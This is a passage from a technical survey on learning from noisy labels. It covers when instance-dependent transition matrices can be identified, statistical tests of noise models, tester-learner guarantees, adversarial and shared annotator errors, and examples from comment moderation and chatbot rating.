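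Even someone who knows T(x) must combine information across items. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave networks the exact matrix to correct for. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell back to that of networks without correction. With one label per item, the loss on an item is lowest when the network is certain of the class most likely to have produced that label. If moderators miss 30% of toxic comments and flag 10% of harmless ones, each label is most likely to be produced by the class it names, so a network that fits each comment perfectly just repeats the labels. The noisy posterior of 0.7 for a toxic comment comes from pooling comments, since a single comment with one label is marked either toxic or harmless.

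### What the assumptions pool

Every solution to this identification problem either adds an assumption that lets us use some items to learn about others, or adds new information about each item. The table lists the main solutions.

| Assumption | What it pools | Can the data contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups of items share a matrix | All items in a group | Not with one label per item |
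| Features are independent given the true label | All items in a group, with features as extra raters | Sometimes |
| Items fall into unknown groups, and features are independent given group and class | All items, with features as extra raters | Sometimes |
| Similar items have similar matrices | Neighboring items | Not with one label per item |
| Every matrix is a mixture of a few basic ones | Items with the same parts or error types | Not with one label per item |
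| Flip rates stay below a limit | Nothing beyond the noisy posterior | Only if true labels are certain |
| Confidence scores are accurate | Nothing beyond the noisy posterior | Only with trusted labels |
| Errors have a particular causal structure | Items with the same error-causing features | Generally not with one label per item |
| Most items share one matrix per annotator | All ordinary items | Yes, with several annotators |

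### Groups with a common matrix

A website might assume that moderators have one pair of error rates for comments in standard English and another for comments in a dialect. Liu and colleagues cite work that groups people by age, gender or race in the same way. Within a group the noise is class-dependent, so the earlier methods apply, but each group needs its own anchor points or repeated labels. Four or more labels per comment could show that a group is too mixed, because there are then more frequencies than unknowns. But the test would also fail if the moderators' errors were correlated.

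Merging groups that differ has a definite cost. Suppose moderators miss 10% of toxic comments in standard English and 70% of those in dialect, and one toxic comment in ten is in dialect. A single matrix will show a miss rate of about 16%, which is 6 points too high for the first group and 54 points too low for the second. Other compromises divide the 60 points differently but cannot reduce the total. Liu and colleagues state the general result for any single estimate T* of two matrices:

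‖T₁ − T*‖ + ‖T₂ − T*‖ ≥ (1/√2) × ‖T₁ − T₂‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the groups have the same rate of wrong flags, the right-hand side is 0.60 in this example. The ordinary triangle inequality gives a stronger bound, without the factor 1/√2, of 0.85.

Correcting with the wrong matrix can be worse than ignoring the noise. In a test on CIFAR-10 by Liu and colleagues, a classifier reached 79.3% accuracy without correction and 82.6% with the correct matrix. It reached 78.1% with a matrix that assigned the classes' error rates in reverse order.

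### Features as extra raters

If a website has only one moderator's label per comment, perhaps other facts about the comment can replace the missing moderators' labels, such as whether it contains a word from a list of insults or whether somebody replied angrily. Liu and colleagues call such features disentangled if they are independent of each other once the true label is known, and informative if a feature has the same distribution in no two classes. They prove that within a known group, one informative label per item identifies the matrix if at least K features are both disentangled and informative.

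The number follows from Kruskal's condition, which for p observations requires the Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 2K + p − 1. The noisy label contributes K, and each of d features contributes at least 2. With p = d + 1,

K + 2d ≥ 2K + d, so d ≥ K.

With two classes, two features and one label do the work of three moderators.

Data can contradict this model. For three yes-or-no observations, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* derives the formula

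M²/(C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃) = 1/(w(1 − w)) − 4,

where w is the share of toxic comments, the Cs are the covariances of the three pairs, and M is the average product of all three deviations from their means. The right-hand side is never negative, because w(1 − w) is at most one quarter. So if insults and angry replies each go with toxic labels, but occur together less often than chance, no error rates can explain the data.

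Conditional independence is a strong assumption for real features. Football threads may contain more insults and more angry replies than gardening threads, even among harmless comments. The theorem identifies whichever hidden division of the comments makes the features independent, and that may be football and gardening instead of toxic and harmless. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, prove that some hidden factors remain recoverable, exactly or approximately, when conditional independence fails in a sufficiently limited way. Their results concern hidden factors in general, not labels, and anyone applying them would still have to justify assuming that the failure is limited enough.

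When the groups are unknown, each combination of group and class becomes a separate hidden class, so G groups give GK hidden classes. Liu and colleagues now count only 1 for the noisy label, so the condition becomes 1 + 2d ≥ 2GK + d, or d ≥ 2GK − 1.

| Classes | Groups | Features needed if groups are known | Features needed if groups are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 99 |

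Each of the 99 features must also distinguish all 50 combinations from one another.

Naming the hidden classes is a more serious problem here than in the last section. Suppose the method finds a set of comments that moderators mark as harmless 90% of the time. These could be harmless comments, of which moderators wrongly flag 10%, or attacks in dialect, of which they miss 90%. The usual rule is to assume that the most common label in each set is correct, but this excludes the groups that moderators mostly get wrong, which the website would most want to find.

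Liu and colleagues used the three networks mentioned in the last section to test whether better-separated features help in practice. The table gives the nearest-neighbor method's average error per entry of the matrix on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

| Training of the network | 30% class-dependent noise | 40% instance-dependent noise | 60% instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On labels with 10% errors | 14.5 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
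| Without labels (SimCLR) | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Without labels, designed to separate features (IPIRM) | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

An error of 14.5 points per entry adds up to 145 over a row's ten entries, out of a maximum of 200, so the first matrix was nearly useless. Most of the improvement came from training without labels, and the design that separates features contributed only the last 0.7 points. The nearest-neighbor method also does not treat features as separate raters, and it may have improved simply because the new representations put images of the same class closer together. For instance-dependent noise, the method estimated one matrix for all images, so the low errors in those columns don't show that it recovered T(x).

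### Similar items and shared parts

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, state that T(x) is unidentifiable without further assumptions, and assume that the closer two items are, the more similar their matrices should be. This assumption fails the check above, because a matrix that is the identity for every item doesn't vary at all and so satisfies it. The assumption is still plausible, since two blurry photographs of cats probably cause similar mistakes, and it makes estimates more stable once something else has ruled out the error-free explanation.

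Another approach builds each matrix from a few basic ones:

T(x) = Σₖ ωₖ(x) × T⁽ᵏ⁾,

where the weights ωₖ(x) add up to 1. In earlier work on "part-dependent" noise, the basic matrices belong to parts of an item. A comment that is half quotation and half sarcasm would have a matrix between those of the two parts. Liu and colleagues treat each distinct set of weights as an unknown group, so in their theory the approach helps only if few sets of weights occur.

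*MIND* (Ren, 2026) applies the idea to labels from AI models, whose errors tend to cluster on thin objects, edges and surfaces without texture. Each basic matrix corresponds to an error mode of this kind. By the paper's theorem, the matrices and weights are identifiable if each mode has a region of the feature space where no other mode is active, and each basic matrix is invertible and diagonally dominant.

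These conditions are not sufficient for identification. If they were, the theorem would imply that, with only one error mode, every class-dependent matrix meeting them is identifiable from single labels. But in the moderation example, with noisy posteriors from 0.15 to 0.80, several matrices, including the identity, met the conditions and fitted the data equally well. In a region where only one error mode operates, the problem reduces to class-dependent noise, and identifying the matrix still requires anchor points or a substitute for them.

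In practice, Ren treats the network's own predictions as the true labels and, for each mode, counts how often each noisy label occurs with each prediction. Like confident learning, this misses any systematic errors that the network has learned to reproduce. Ren's bound on the approximation error shrinks as the number of modes to the power −1/D, where D is the number of dimensions along which the noise varies. With D = 5, halving the bound takes 32 times as many modes.

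### Bounded flip rates and certain truths

The bounded noise model assumes that the features determine the true label and that no flip rate reaches one half. Under these assumptions, the more common label at each item is the true one, and the share of the other label is the flip rate. For example, a comment with a noisy posterior of 0.7 for "toxic" is toxic, and moderators miss it 30% of the time. Feng and colleagues note that most earlier theoretical work assumes that the features determine the true label, often without allowing for ambiguous items.

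Data can contradict the combined assumptions that every true label is certain and that no flip rate exceeds a given limit, provided the limit is well below one half. If flip rates are at most 30%, an item whose true label is certain can't have a noisy posterior between 0.3 and 0.7. If many of the website's comments fall in that range, some are ambiguous or the limit is wrong. A limit of 49% would rule out only posteriors between 0.49 and 0.51.

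Without certainty, the limit gives a range for the clean posterior instead of a value. If neither flip rate exceeds b, an item with noisy posterior p has a clean posterior between (p − b)/(1 − b) and p/(1 − b), with both bounds clipped to [0, 1]. For p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the range is 0.625 to 0.875, so the comment is more likely toxic than not. The same is true of every comment with p above (1 + b)/2, which is 0.6 here. A website that can assume its moderators mislabel any given comment at most 20% of the time could therefore classify many comments correctly without learning T(x).

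*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) obtains certainty by replacing the true label with the Bayes optimal label, which is the most probable true label given the features. The first two explanations in the opening example then agree, because in both, toxic is the most probable label and moderators depart from it 30% of the time. Finding the Bayes optimal label from noisy data still requires assuming that the noise doesn't change which label is most probable.

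The new quantity is easier to estimate but means something different. In the second explanation, only 14% of the labels are wrong, and the other departures are correct labels of comments that happened to be harmless. The difference may not matter for training a classifier, but it makes the 30% unsuitable as a measure of how good the moderators are.

### Confidence scores

Annotators or models can also attach a confidence score to each label, meaning the probability that this label is correct. In the opening example, scores would tell the first two explanations apart:

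| | A "toxic" label is correct | A "harmless" label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly toxic, 30% missed | 100% | 0% |
| Clean posterior 0.7, error rates 10% and 23.3% | 90% | 77% |

With both scores and the noisy posterior, Bayes' rule gives the clean posterior and both error rates. If the website has only one score, say that a toxic label would be correct 90% of the time, the clean posterior could be anything from 0.63 to 0.93. Because a comment with one label has only one score, the other must come from similar comments or a further assumption.

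The scores stand in for the unknown true labels, so they have to be accurate. A moderator who doesn't recognize an insult in dialect may be entirely confident that the comment is harmless. The labels and scores would then show no sign of the mistake, and only trusted labels could reveal it.

### Causal structure

*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) assumes that the true label and a hidden factor together produce the item. For example, the digit someone intends to write and their handwriting together produce the image. Images of the same digit should then resemble each other, so how they cluster gives information about the true classes, regardless of their labels.

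This structure alone does not exclude the error-free explanation, because any joint distribution of items and noisy labels can be described as one in which the noisy label and some hidden factor produced the item. The information comes from the limits that the network's design and training place on how complicated this process can be. The paper describes this as encouraging identifiability, which is fair.

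*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides the features into a part that causes the true label and a part that contributes to errors. For a comment, these could be its meaning and its spelling. The paper proves that the transition matrix is identifiable if one can recover the part that contributes to errors. Comments with the same spelling habits then form a group. The method also treats the labels of "reliable" examples as true, so consistent mistakes that look reliable are again a problem.

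The two papers assume opposite causal directions. In the first, the label produces the features, and in the second, some features produce the label. The first assumption fits handwriting, where the writer's intention comes before the image. The second is better for toxicity, since a comment is toxic because of what it says. There may then be no clusters to exploit, because comments can vary continuously from friendly to abusive. Choosing between the assumptions requires knowledge of the subject, because noisy labels alone are generally not enough.

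### A few exceptions among many ordinary items

Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, assume that each annotator has one fixed matrix on most items, as in the Dawid-Skene model. On the remaining items, the outliers, the annotators may err in any other way. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the general problem of separating item-dependent matrices from the classifier "fundamentally challenging", even with several annotators, and presents the outlier model as a way to restore identifiability.

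The restriction does not help when there is only one annotator. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu prove that the identity matrix, combined with a classifier that predicts the noisy labels, then fits perfectly and detects no outliers.

Outliers can be detected when several annotators label the same items. Suppose moderators A, B and C would mark a certainly toxic comment as toxic with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a certainly harmless one with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Each comment can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its three noisy posteriors. Ordinary comments lie on the line between (0.9, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.2). For example, a comment with a clean posterior of one half is at (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). A comment at (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) is off the line, so at least one moderator must have treated it unusually. With K classes, the ordinary items lie in a K-dimensional subspace of a much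 larger space, and outliers usually fall outside it.

An attack in a dialect that none of the three moderators understands would be at (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), the same point as a harmless comment. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that no outlier's deviation lies within the subspace. Adding annotators makes this assumption safer unless they all share the same blind spot.

Finding the line does not settle the error rates either. The same points would arise if A never made a mistake and the other two erred relative to A. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu therefore need further conditions, and they prove two theorems:

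- The first assumes that for each class there is an item that almost certainly belongs to it, and an annotator who assigns that label to nearly all members of the class and almost nobody else. The matrices and the classifier are then approximately recoverable, up to the naming of the classes, and the method finds exactly the right outliers once it has enough labels.
- The second replaces those conditions with "sufficiently scattered" clean posteriors and selects the solution with the smallest volume, as volume minimization does for one annotator. As the number of labels grows without limit, the estimated matrices become exact, again up to naming.

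In both theorems the user supplies an upper limit on the number of outliers, which can be at most half of the items. If the limit is too high, the method still catches all the outliers but also discards some ordinary items. The method does not estimate the outliers' own matrices, so the website can use it to learn which comments are unusual but not how often moderators get them wrong.

Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu compared their method with eleven others on images labeled by people. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifier on test images:

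| Dataset | Annotators | Average error rate | Outlier method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 3 | 18% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| LabelMe | 59 | 26% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-15N | 100 | 43% | 93.7% | 81.1% |

The gain on ImageNet-15N is large, although results there varied by about three points between runs. On LabelMe the difference is within the usual variation. For every method, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu named the classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, which requires correct labels that a user might not have. The images with the highest outlier scores do look harder to label, with blur or cluttered backgrounds. Higher accuracy and plausible examples suggest that the model is useful, but they don't establish that the estimated matrices are right.

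Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu assume that outliers are rare, but acknowledge that this may not hold, since in principle every label could depend on the item. Labels from several moderators can provide evidence that most comments lie far from any common line, provided the classifier estimates the moderators' noisy posteriors well.

### Totals without item-level rates

A website that can't justify any of these assumptions may still be able to estimate what share of its comments are toxic, because the share marked toxic depends on the error rates only through their averages. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes this approach to labels from language models. It doesn't assume conditional independence, and it uses trusted labels to bound the error rates instead of estimating them exactly.

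Suppose moderators mark 40% of comments as toxic, and a check against trusted labels shows that on average they miss at most 20% of toxic comments and wrongly flag at most 15% of harmless ones. If they wrongly flag 15% of harmless comments and miss no toxic ones, the share of toxic comments is (0.40 − 0.15)/0.85 = 29%. If they wrongly flag none and miss 20% of toxic comments, the share is 0.40/0.80 = 50%. The true share lies between 29% and 50%, regardless of which comments the moderators find difficult.

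## Testing which noise model fits

Data with one label per item cannot rule out most of the assumptions in the last section. Whether they can rule out class-dependent noise depends on whether every item has one definite true class. For example, the moderators miss 30% of toxic comments and flag 10% of harmless ones. If a comment's text always determines whether it is toxic, the noisy posterior is 0.7 for every toxic comment and 0.1 for every harmless one. If the website then found comments at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, it could reject class-dependent noise, because two true classes can produce only two values. But if some texts are ambiguous, class-dependent noise can also produce 0.4, which is the noisy posterior of a comment that is equally likely to be toxic or harmless.

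In general, K definite classes allow at most K distinct noisy posteriors, one for each row of T, so a continuum of values refutes the model whatever the error rates are. The table shows which noisy posteriors each model allows with two classes:

| Noise model | Every true label is certain | Items may be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, rate ε | Only ε and 1 − ε | Anything from ε to 1 − ε |
| Class-dependent | Only β and 1 − α | Anything from β to 1 − α |
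| Bounded by b | 0 to b, and 1 − b to 1 | Anything |
| General instance-dependent | Anything | Anything |

The last column rules out nothing in practice, because ε, α and β are unknown and may all be zero, which is the error-free explanation. Ruling out uniform or class-dependent noise from single labels therefore requires some knowledge of the true labels.

The test also requires noisy posteriors, which the website doesn't have because it collects only one label per comment and most comments occur only once. Goel and colleagues call a direct test of uniform noise impossible for this reason. A classifier can estimate the noisy posteriors by pooling similar comments, but it averages over toxic and harmless comments that resemble each other. Its predictions will therefore form a continuum even if the true noisy posteriors are only 0.1 and 0.7, so a smooth histogram of predictions does not rule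 out uniform noise.

Many labels of the same comment are better evidence. Under class-dependent noise, all the labels of a comment with a single true label come from one row of T, however unclear its text. If 50 of these moderators label it independently, either about 35 or about 5 will mark it toxic, so the counts across all comments should form two clusters. Many comments with around 20 toxic marks would refute class-dependent noise, unless those comments have no single true label or the moderators share errors, which the next section discusses.

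### Equal or unequal error rates

With two classes, uniform noise is class-dependent noise with α = β. Poyiadzi and colleagues test for a difference between the two rates by using comments that an expert knows to be coin tosses as anchor points. The noisy posterior of such a comment is (1 − α + β)/2, so it is 0.5 if the rates are equal and 0.4 for rates of 0.3 and 0.1. (One displayed equation in the paper reverses the sign, which would give 0.6.) The test has three steps:

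1. Fit a logistic regression to the noisy labels. This model treats the log-odds of a toxic label as a weighted sum of the comment's features.
2. Compute the predicted probability of a toxic label for the anchor point, and its standard error. Near 0.5, this is a quarter of the standard error of the log-odds.
3. Subtract 0.5 from the prediction and divide by the standard error. If the result, z, is below −1.96 or above 1.96, reject equal rates at the 5% level.

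The power of the test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. A difference of 0.2 between the error rates moves the noisy posterior by only 0.1, so the prediction has to be fairly precise:

| Difference between α and β | Standard error 0.05 | Standard error 0.025 | Standard error 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 17% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 52% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 52% | 98% | nearly 100% |

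These figures come from the paper's power formula, with the variance corrected for another mistake in the same equation. Detecting half the difference takes about four times as many labels, because the standard error must also be halved. In simulations with 500 to 5,000 labels, Poyiadzi and colleagues found that power rose, as expected, with the number of labels, the number of anchor points and the difference between the rates.

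In their analysis, the variance of the average prediction over k random anchor points falls as 1/k. This cannot continue indefinitely, because every prediction comes from the same fitted model. If the model puts the boundary between toxic and harmless slightly too far to one side, the error affects its predictions at all the anchor points.

Few experts could say that a comment's chance of being toxic is exactly one half. Suppose the true chance may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the standard error is 0.025. With one such anchor point and perfectly clean labels, the test would wrongly indicate unequal error rates about half the time. With 32 anchor points, the expert's errors mostly cancel, and false alarms fall to about 7%. The errors won't cancel if they are all in the same direction. For example, if the comments the expert judged to have an even chance of being toxic are really 45% toxic,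 clean labels will look as if the moderators' error rates differ by 0.1.

A prediction close to 0.5 doesn't mean that the labels are good, because moderators who mislabel 40% of both classes would produce it too. A rejection is also hard to interpret unless the noise is known to be class-dependent. For example, moderators told to leave doubtful comments up will mark most comments that are equally likely to be harmful or harmless as harmless, even if they make equally few mistakes on clear cases of both classes.

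Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest that anchor points at several levels could extend the test to instance-dependent noise. Under class-dependent noise, the noisy posterior is a linear function of the clean posterior. For the moderators with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, clean posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become noisy posteriors of 0.22, 0.40 and 0.58. If the middle value were 0.30 instead, the three points would not lie on a line, which would count against any single noise matrix. This extension requires an expert who can recognize comments with a 20% or 80% chance of being toxic, which seems harder than recognizing those with a 50% chance.

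The test also depends on the logistic curve having the right shape. For example, if comments are toxic mostly when they are very short or very long, a model with a single slope for length would misjudge the anchor point even with clean labels. Uniform noise itself also distorts the curve. With 20% errors, the noisy posterior levels off at 0.2 and 0.8, while a logistic curve continues towards 0 and 1.

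Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood*, replace the single curve with a local logistic model fitted around each anchor point. They give nearby items more weight and use cross-validation to choose how fast the weight falls with distance. This handles data that no straight boundary can separate, such as four clusters at the corners of a square with opposite corners in the same class. They recommend the original test only to users who know that all its assumptions hold.

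The local version's estimate converges more slowly as data accumulate, and it centers on an average over the neighborhood instead of the value at the anchor point. Yang and colleagues do not correct this bias. If the bias is as large as the standard error, the test will reject equal rates too often. Collecting more labels may not help, because the standard error shrinks along with the bias.

### Class-dependent or item-dependent errors

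To create CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues had 747 workers relabel CIFAR-10, with three different workers labeling each image. Measured against the official labels, the three sets of labels had error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6%. The majority label was wrong for 9.0% of the images, and at least one worker was wrong on 40.2%. If the noise were uniform and the workers erred independently, at least one worker would be wrong on 44%. The errors therefore fell on fewer images than they would under uniform noise, though this could be because some classes are harder than others.

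The first section mentioned how Wei and colleagues tested whether images within a class also differ. In detail, the steps were:

1. Train a network on the official labels, and use its internal representation to describe each image as a list of numbers.
2. Divide the images of each official class into five clusters with similar representations, which makes 50 clusters.
3. Compute the share of each of the ten worker labels in every cluster.
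4. Generate artificial class-dependent labels with the same average matrix, compute their shares in the same way, and measure the squared distance between the human and artificial shares in each cluster.
5. For comparison, measure the distance between the shares of artificial labels in two clusterings that differ only because of random alterations to the images.

They repeated this ten times with different alterations and compared the two kinds of distance with a t-test. The human labels were much further from the artificial ones than the artificial ones were from each other, with p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. When the classes were tested separately, every class except automobiles had a p-value below 0.05.

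The ten repetitions are not independent evidence, because they used the same images and human labels and differed only in how images were assigned to clusters. If the t-test treated all 500 distances of each kind as independent, its statistic was about 13. If the ten repetitions together contained no more information than one, the statistic should be about 4, and p about 10⁻⁴. That would still be strong evidence against class-dependent noise, but a p-value of 10⁻³⁶ greatly overstates it.

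A shuffling test would avoid the problem. If errors depend only on the class, the labels within an official class are interchangeable, so one could shuffle them among the images of that class thousands of times and count how often the clusters differ at least as much as they do in the real data.

In CIFAR-100N, one worker labeled each image, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. The same procedure gave p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ overall on this dataset, but only about half of the 100 classes had a p-value below 0.05. Wei and colleagues conclude that errors in the remaining classes may be class-dependent. The test could also miss considerable differences in these classes, because each has only 500 images, a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10, and a cluster contains only about 100 labels.

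This test requires the official labels, because without them we couldn't tell whether a cluster with many "truck" labels contains trucks or automobiles that workers often mistake for trucks. A website that ran the same procedure on its comments labeled toxic would find differences between clusters under any noise model, because the clusters would contain different shares of truly toxic comments. Errors in the official labels could also look like item-dependent noise if the mislabeled images were concentrated in particular clusters.

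Even without official labels, the dataset rules out the simple model in which one matrix describes every worker. Because the batches were random, they should contain equally difficult images, and under this model the workers should agree about equally often in each. But all three workers agreed on 70% of the images in one batch and only 40% in another. Wei and colleagues suspect that some workers in the second batch deliberately submitted poor labels. The comparison shows that the errors depend on who does the labeling, but it doesn't show whether they also depend on the image.

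A further piece of evidence comes from training. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on the human labels and on artificial class-dependent labels with the same matrix, then measured accuracy on correctly labeled test images:

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
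| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

If the human errors were class-dependent, the last two columns would be about equal. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap between them to workers' tendency to mislabel confusing images, because a network memorizes those wrong labels more easily than random ones. Correcting for the noise matrix still left a gap of 7 points on the CIFAR-10N label set with 40% errors, as expected if the errors do not follow one matrix.

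But the size of the gap depends on the training method. DivideMix, which treats images with suspicious labels as unlabeled, did almost as well with human errors as with artificial ones. ELR did slightly better with human errors on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the gap was small for every method, despite the small p-value. So a test can firmly reject class-dependent noise on a dataset where assuming it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

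### Bounded or adversarial errors

Goel and colleagues take a different approach. Instead of checking the noise itself, they check the properties of the data that a learner needs. Their algorithm is a tester-learner, which either rejects the dataset or accepts it and returns a classifier. It looks for a halfspace, a classifier that draws a flat boundary through the origin and assigns one label to each side. If opt is the lowest rate at which any halfspace disagrees with the labels, and ε is the tolerance, the algorithm has two guarantees, each of which holds with high probability:

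- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its classifier disagrees with at most a share opt + ε of the labels.
- **Completeness:** it accepts if the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a halfspace determines the true labels, and the noise is bounded by a limit below one half.

Completeness depends on all these assumptions, but soundness does not depend on any of them.

The algorithm first runs an existing learner for bounded noise to get a candidate classifier. It then has to show that no other halfspace is much better. Another halfspace can do better only on the points between its boundary and the candidate's, because the two classify all other points the same way.

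Suppose the limit on flip rates is 30%, and the rival's boundary is tilted 18 degrees from the candidate's. With Gaussian features, the two disagree on 18/180 = 10% of the points. If the candidate gets 30% of all labels wrong and these errors are spread evenly, only the rival matches the label on 3% of the data and only the candidate does on 7%, so the rival is clearly worse. The tests allow 20% leeway in this example, but the rival is still worse, with at most 3.6% of the data where only it matches the label, compared with at least 4.4% for the candidate.

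The algorithm therefore checks that the candidate does not disagree with too many labels, that the features are distributed roughly as expected, and that the candidate's errors are not concentrated in a region where a rival could make fewer. The number of rivals grows exponentially with the number of features, d, so the algorithm cannot check each one separately. It cuts the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compares certain averages in each strip with their Gaussian values. Goel and colleagues prove that these averages are enough to cover all rivals at once. The algorithm checks only that there are not too many errors in any direction, not that there are enough, because bounded noise permits regions with few errors or none.

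The table compares running times with those of ordinary learners, which do not have to test their assumptions. It leaves out constants and minor factors in the exponents:

| Noise | Ordinary learner | Tester-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded by a fixed limit below one half | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Flip rates up to one half | d^(log(1/ε)) × 2^(poly(1/ε)) | d^(1/ε²) |
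| Adversarial | d^(1/ε²) | d^(1/ε²) |

In a running time of d^(1/ε²), halving the tolerance ε quadruples the exponent. Goel and colleagues suggest running their fast algorithm first and a slow one only if the fast one rejects. Even the fast algorithm slows down as the limit approaches one half, because the degree of the polynomial grows.

Acceptance does not prove that the noise is bounded. For example, if an adversary flipped every label in a tiny region, the flip rate there would be 100%, but the effect on the classifier's error could be too small for the tests to detect. The dataset may also contain no label errors. If moderators label every comment correctly but no flat boundary separates toxic from harmless comments, the algorithm treats the exceptions as noise.

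The certificate also applies to the labels in the dataset, not the true ones. Under bounded noise, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true labels, but a website that relied on this would be assuming that the noise is bounded, which acceptance does not prove.

### When every label may be a coin toss

If the flip rate is exactly one half, the labels are fair coin tosses, and learning is trivial because every classifier is wrong half the time. A tester-learner for noise up to this rate has a much harder task, because it must accept such labels and therefore certify that no halfspace does noticeably better than 50% accuracy.

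A fast tester-learner for this noise level could detect hidden patterns in a dataset's labels. If it rejects the dataset, or accepts it and returns a classifier that is right noticeably more than half the time, one would conclude that there is a pattern. Otherwise, one would conclude that the labels are coin tosses. But earlier researchers had constructed datasets with a hidden halfspace pattern that fast algorithms cannot tell from coin tosses, at least under certain conditions. Goel and colleagues conclude that no fast tester-learner exists at this noise level under the same conditions.

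The result has two versions. One assumes that learning with errors (LWE) takes nearly exponential time. In LWE, someone receives lists of numbers, each with an answer, and must decide whether the answers are random or come from the same secret weighted sum of the numbers plus a small error, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Under this assumption, no tester-learner runs in polynomial time once the tolerance ε shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d).

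The version behind the d^(1/ε²) entry in the table does not assume that LWE is hard, but it applies only to statistical-query algorithms. These learn about the data through approximate averages, and include gradient descent and most other common methods.

In November 2026, Anthropic released results that included a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE (Aaronson, *Now It Can Be Told*, 2026). These variants of LWE add algebraic structure to make encryption more efficient. The hardness result for tester-learners uses plain LWE, which has no such structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them.

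The new algorithm's running time grows slowly with the degree of the algebraic structure but exponentially in a power of the rank, according to a comment by Aaronson that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Plain LWE has degree 1 and all its size is in the rank, so the algorithm offers no advantage there. It therefore doesn't undermine the hardness assumption that Goel and colleagues use. Even a fast quantum algorithm for plain LWE would not by itself give ordinary computers a fast tester-learner.

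### An adversary who imitates chance

The hard datasets in these proofs contain a pattern that no fast test can distinguish from chance. An adversary can also imitate a random process exactly. The adversary's data then have the same distribution as data from the real process, so every test of that process accepts both equally often, regardless of the number of labels or the tester's computing power.

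An adversary who flips labels with the same probabilities as the random process does no more harm than that process. A more dangerous adversary picks a false set of labels and makes the data look as if random noise had been added to them. Suppose moderators mislabel 20% of comments at random, and 100 of a website's 10,000 comments are attacks on one politician. A group of moderators agrees to protect the attacker by marking each of these comments as harmless with probability 0.8. The labels on the attacks now look exactly like the labels on harmless comments with 20% noise. The dataset contains about 2,060 errors instead of 2,000, and it passes any test for uniform noise. A classifier trained on it will label attacks on this politician as harmless.

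This is harder for the adversary when the tester knows something about the true labels. If a halfspace determines the true labels of Gaussian data, the group cannot make an exception for one topic without leaving a pattern that a halfspace with uniform noise would not produce. The group can still imitate uniform noise around a different halfspace. To tilt the boundary by 18 degrees, it must flip 80% of the labels instead of 20% in a tenth of the data, which raises the overall error rate from 20% to 26%. Someone who knew the usual error rate might notice the increase, but a test that estimates the rate from the labels would accept them as having uniform noise.

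The certificate from Goel and colleagues still guarantees that no halfspace agrees with the observed labels much better than the one it returns, even if an adversary chose every label. The website can also predict how the same moderators will label similar comments, as long as they behave as before. But it needs trusted labels or an assumption about the moderators to infer which comments are toxic.

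The website can also limit an adversary by controlling who labels what. If it assigns comments at random and 5% of its moderators are in the group, those moderators will receive about 5% of the attacks on the politician. Even if they clear every attack they receive, the expected error rate on these comments rises only from 20% to 24%, provided that the other moderators err at their usual rate. This is far below the 50% above which most of the labels would be wrong.

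## Errors that annotators share

Assigning comments at random limits the damage from a few moderators who collude, because the others outvote them. It doesn't help when all the moderators make the same mistake without colluding, for instance because they all trust a confident tone. Methods that infer accuracy from agreement then overrate them.

### A mistake that leaves no trace

Suppose raters approve or reject a chatbot's answers according to how good the answers look, and 60% of the answers look good. Each rater approves a good-looking answer with probability 0.9 and any other answer with probability 0.2, independently of the other raters. If the good-looking answers are exactly the good ones, this is the worked example from the section on repeated labels, and three labels per answer are enough to recover the 60% and both approval probabilities.

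Now suppose that a sixth of the good-looking answers are bad, perhaps because they contain a well-written falsehood. The raters behave as before and the answers look as they did before, so the labels have exactly the same distribution, however many the website collects per answer. But the raters are now less accurate:

| | Looks match quality | A sixth of good-looking answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
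| Share of answers that are good | 60% | 50% |
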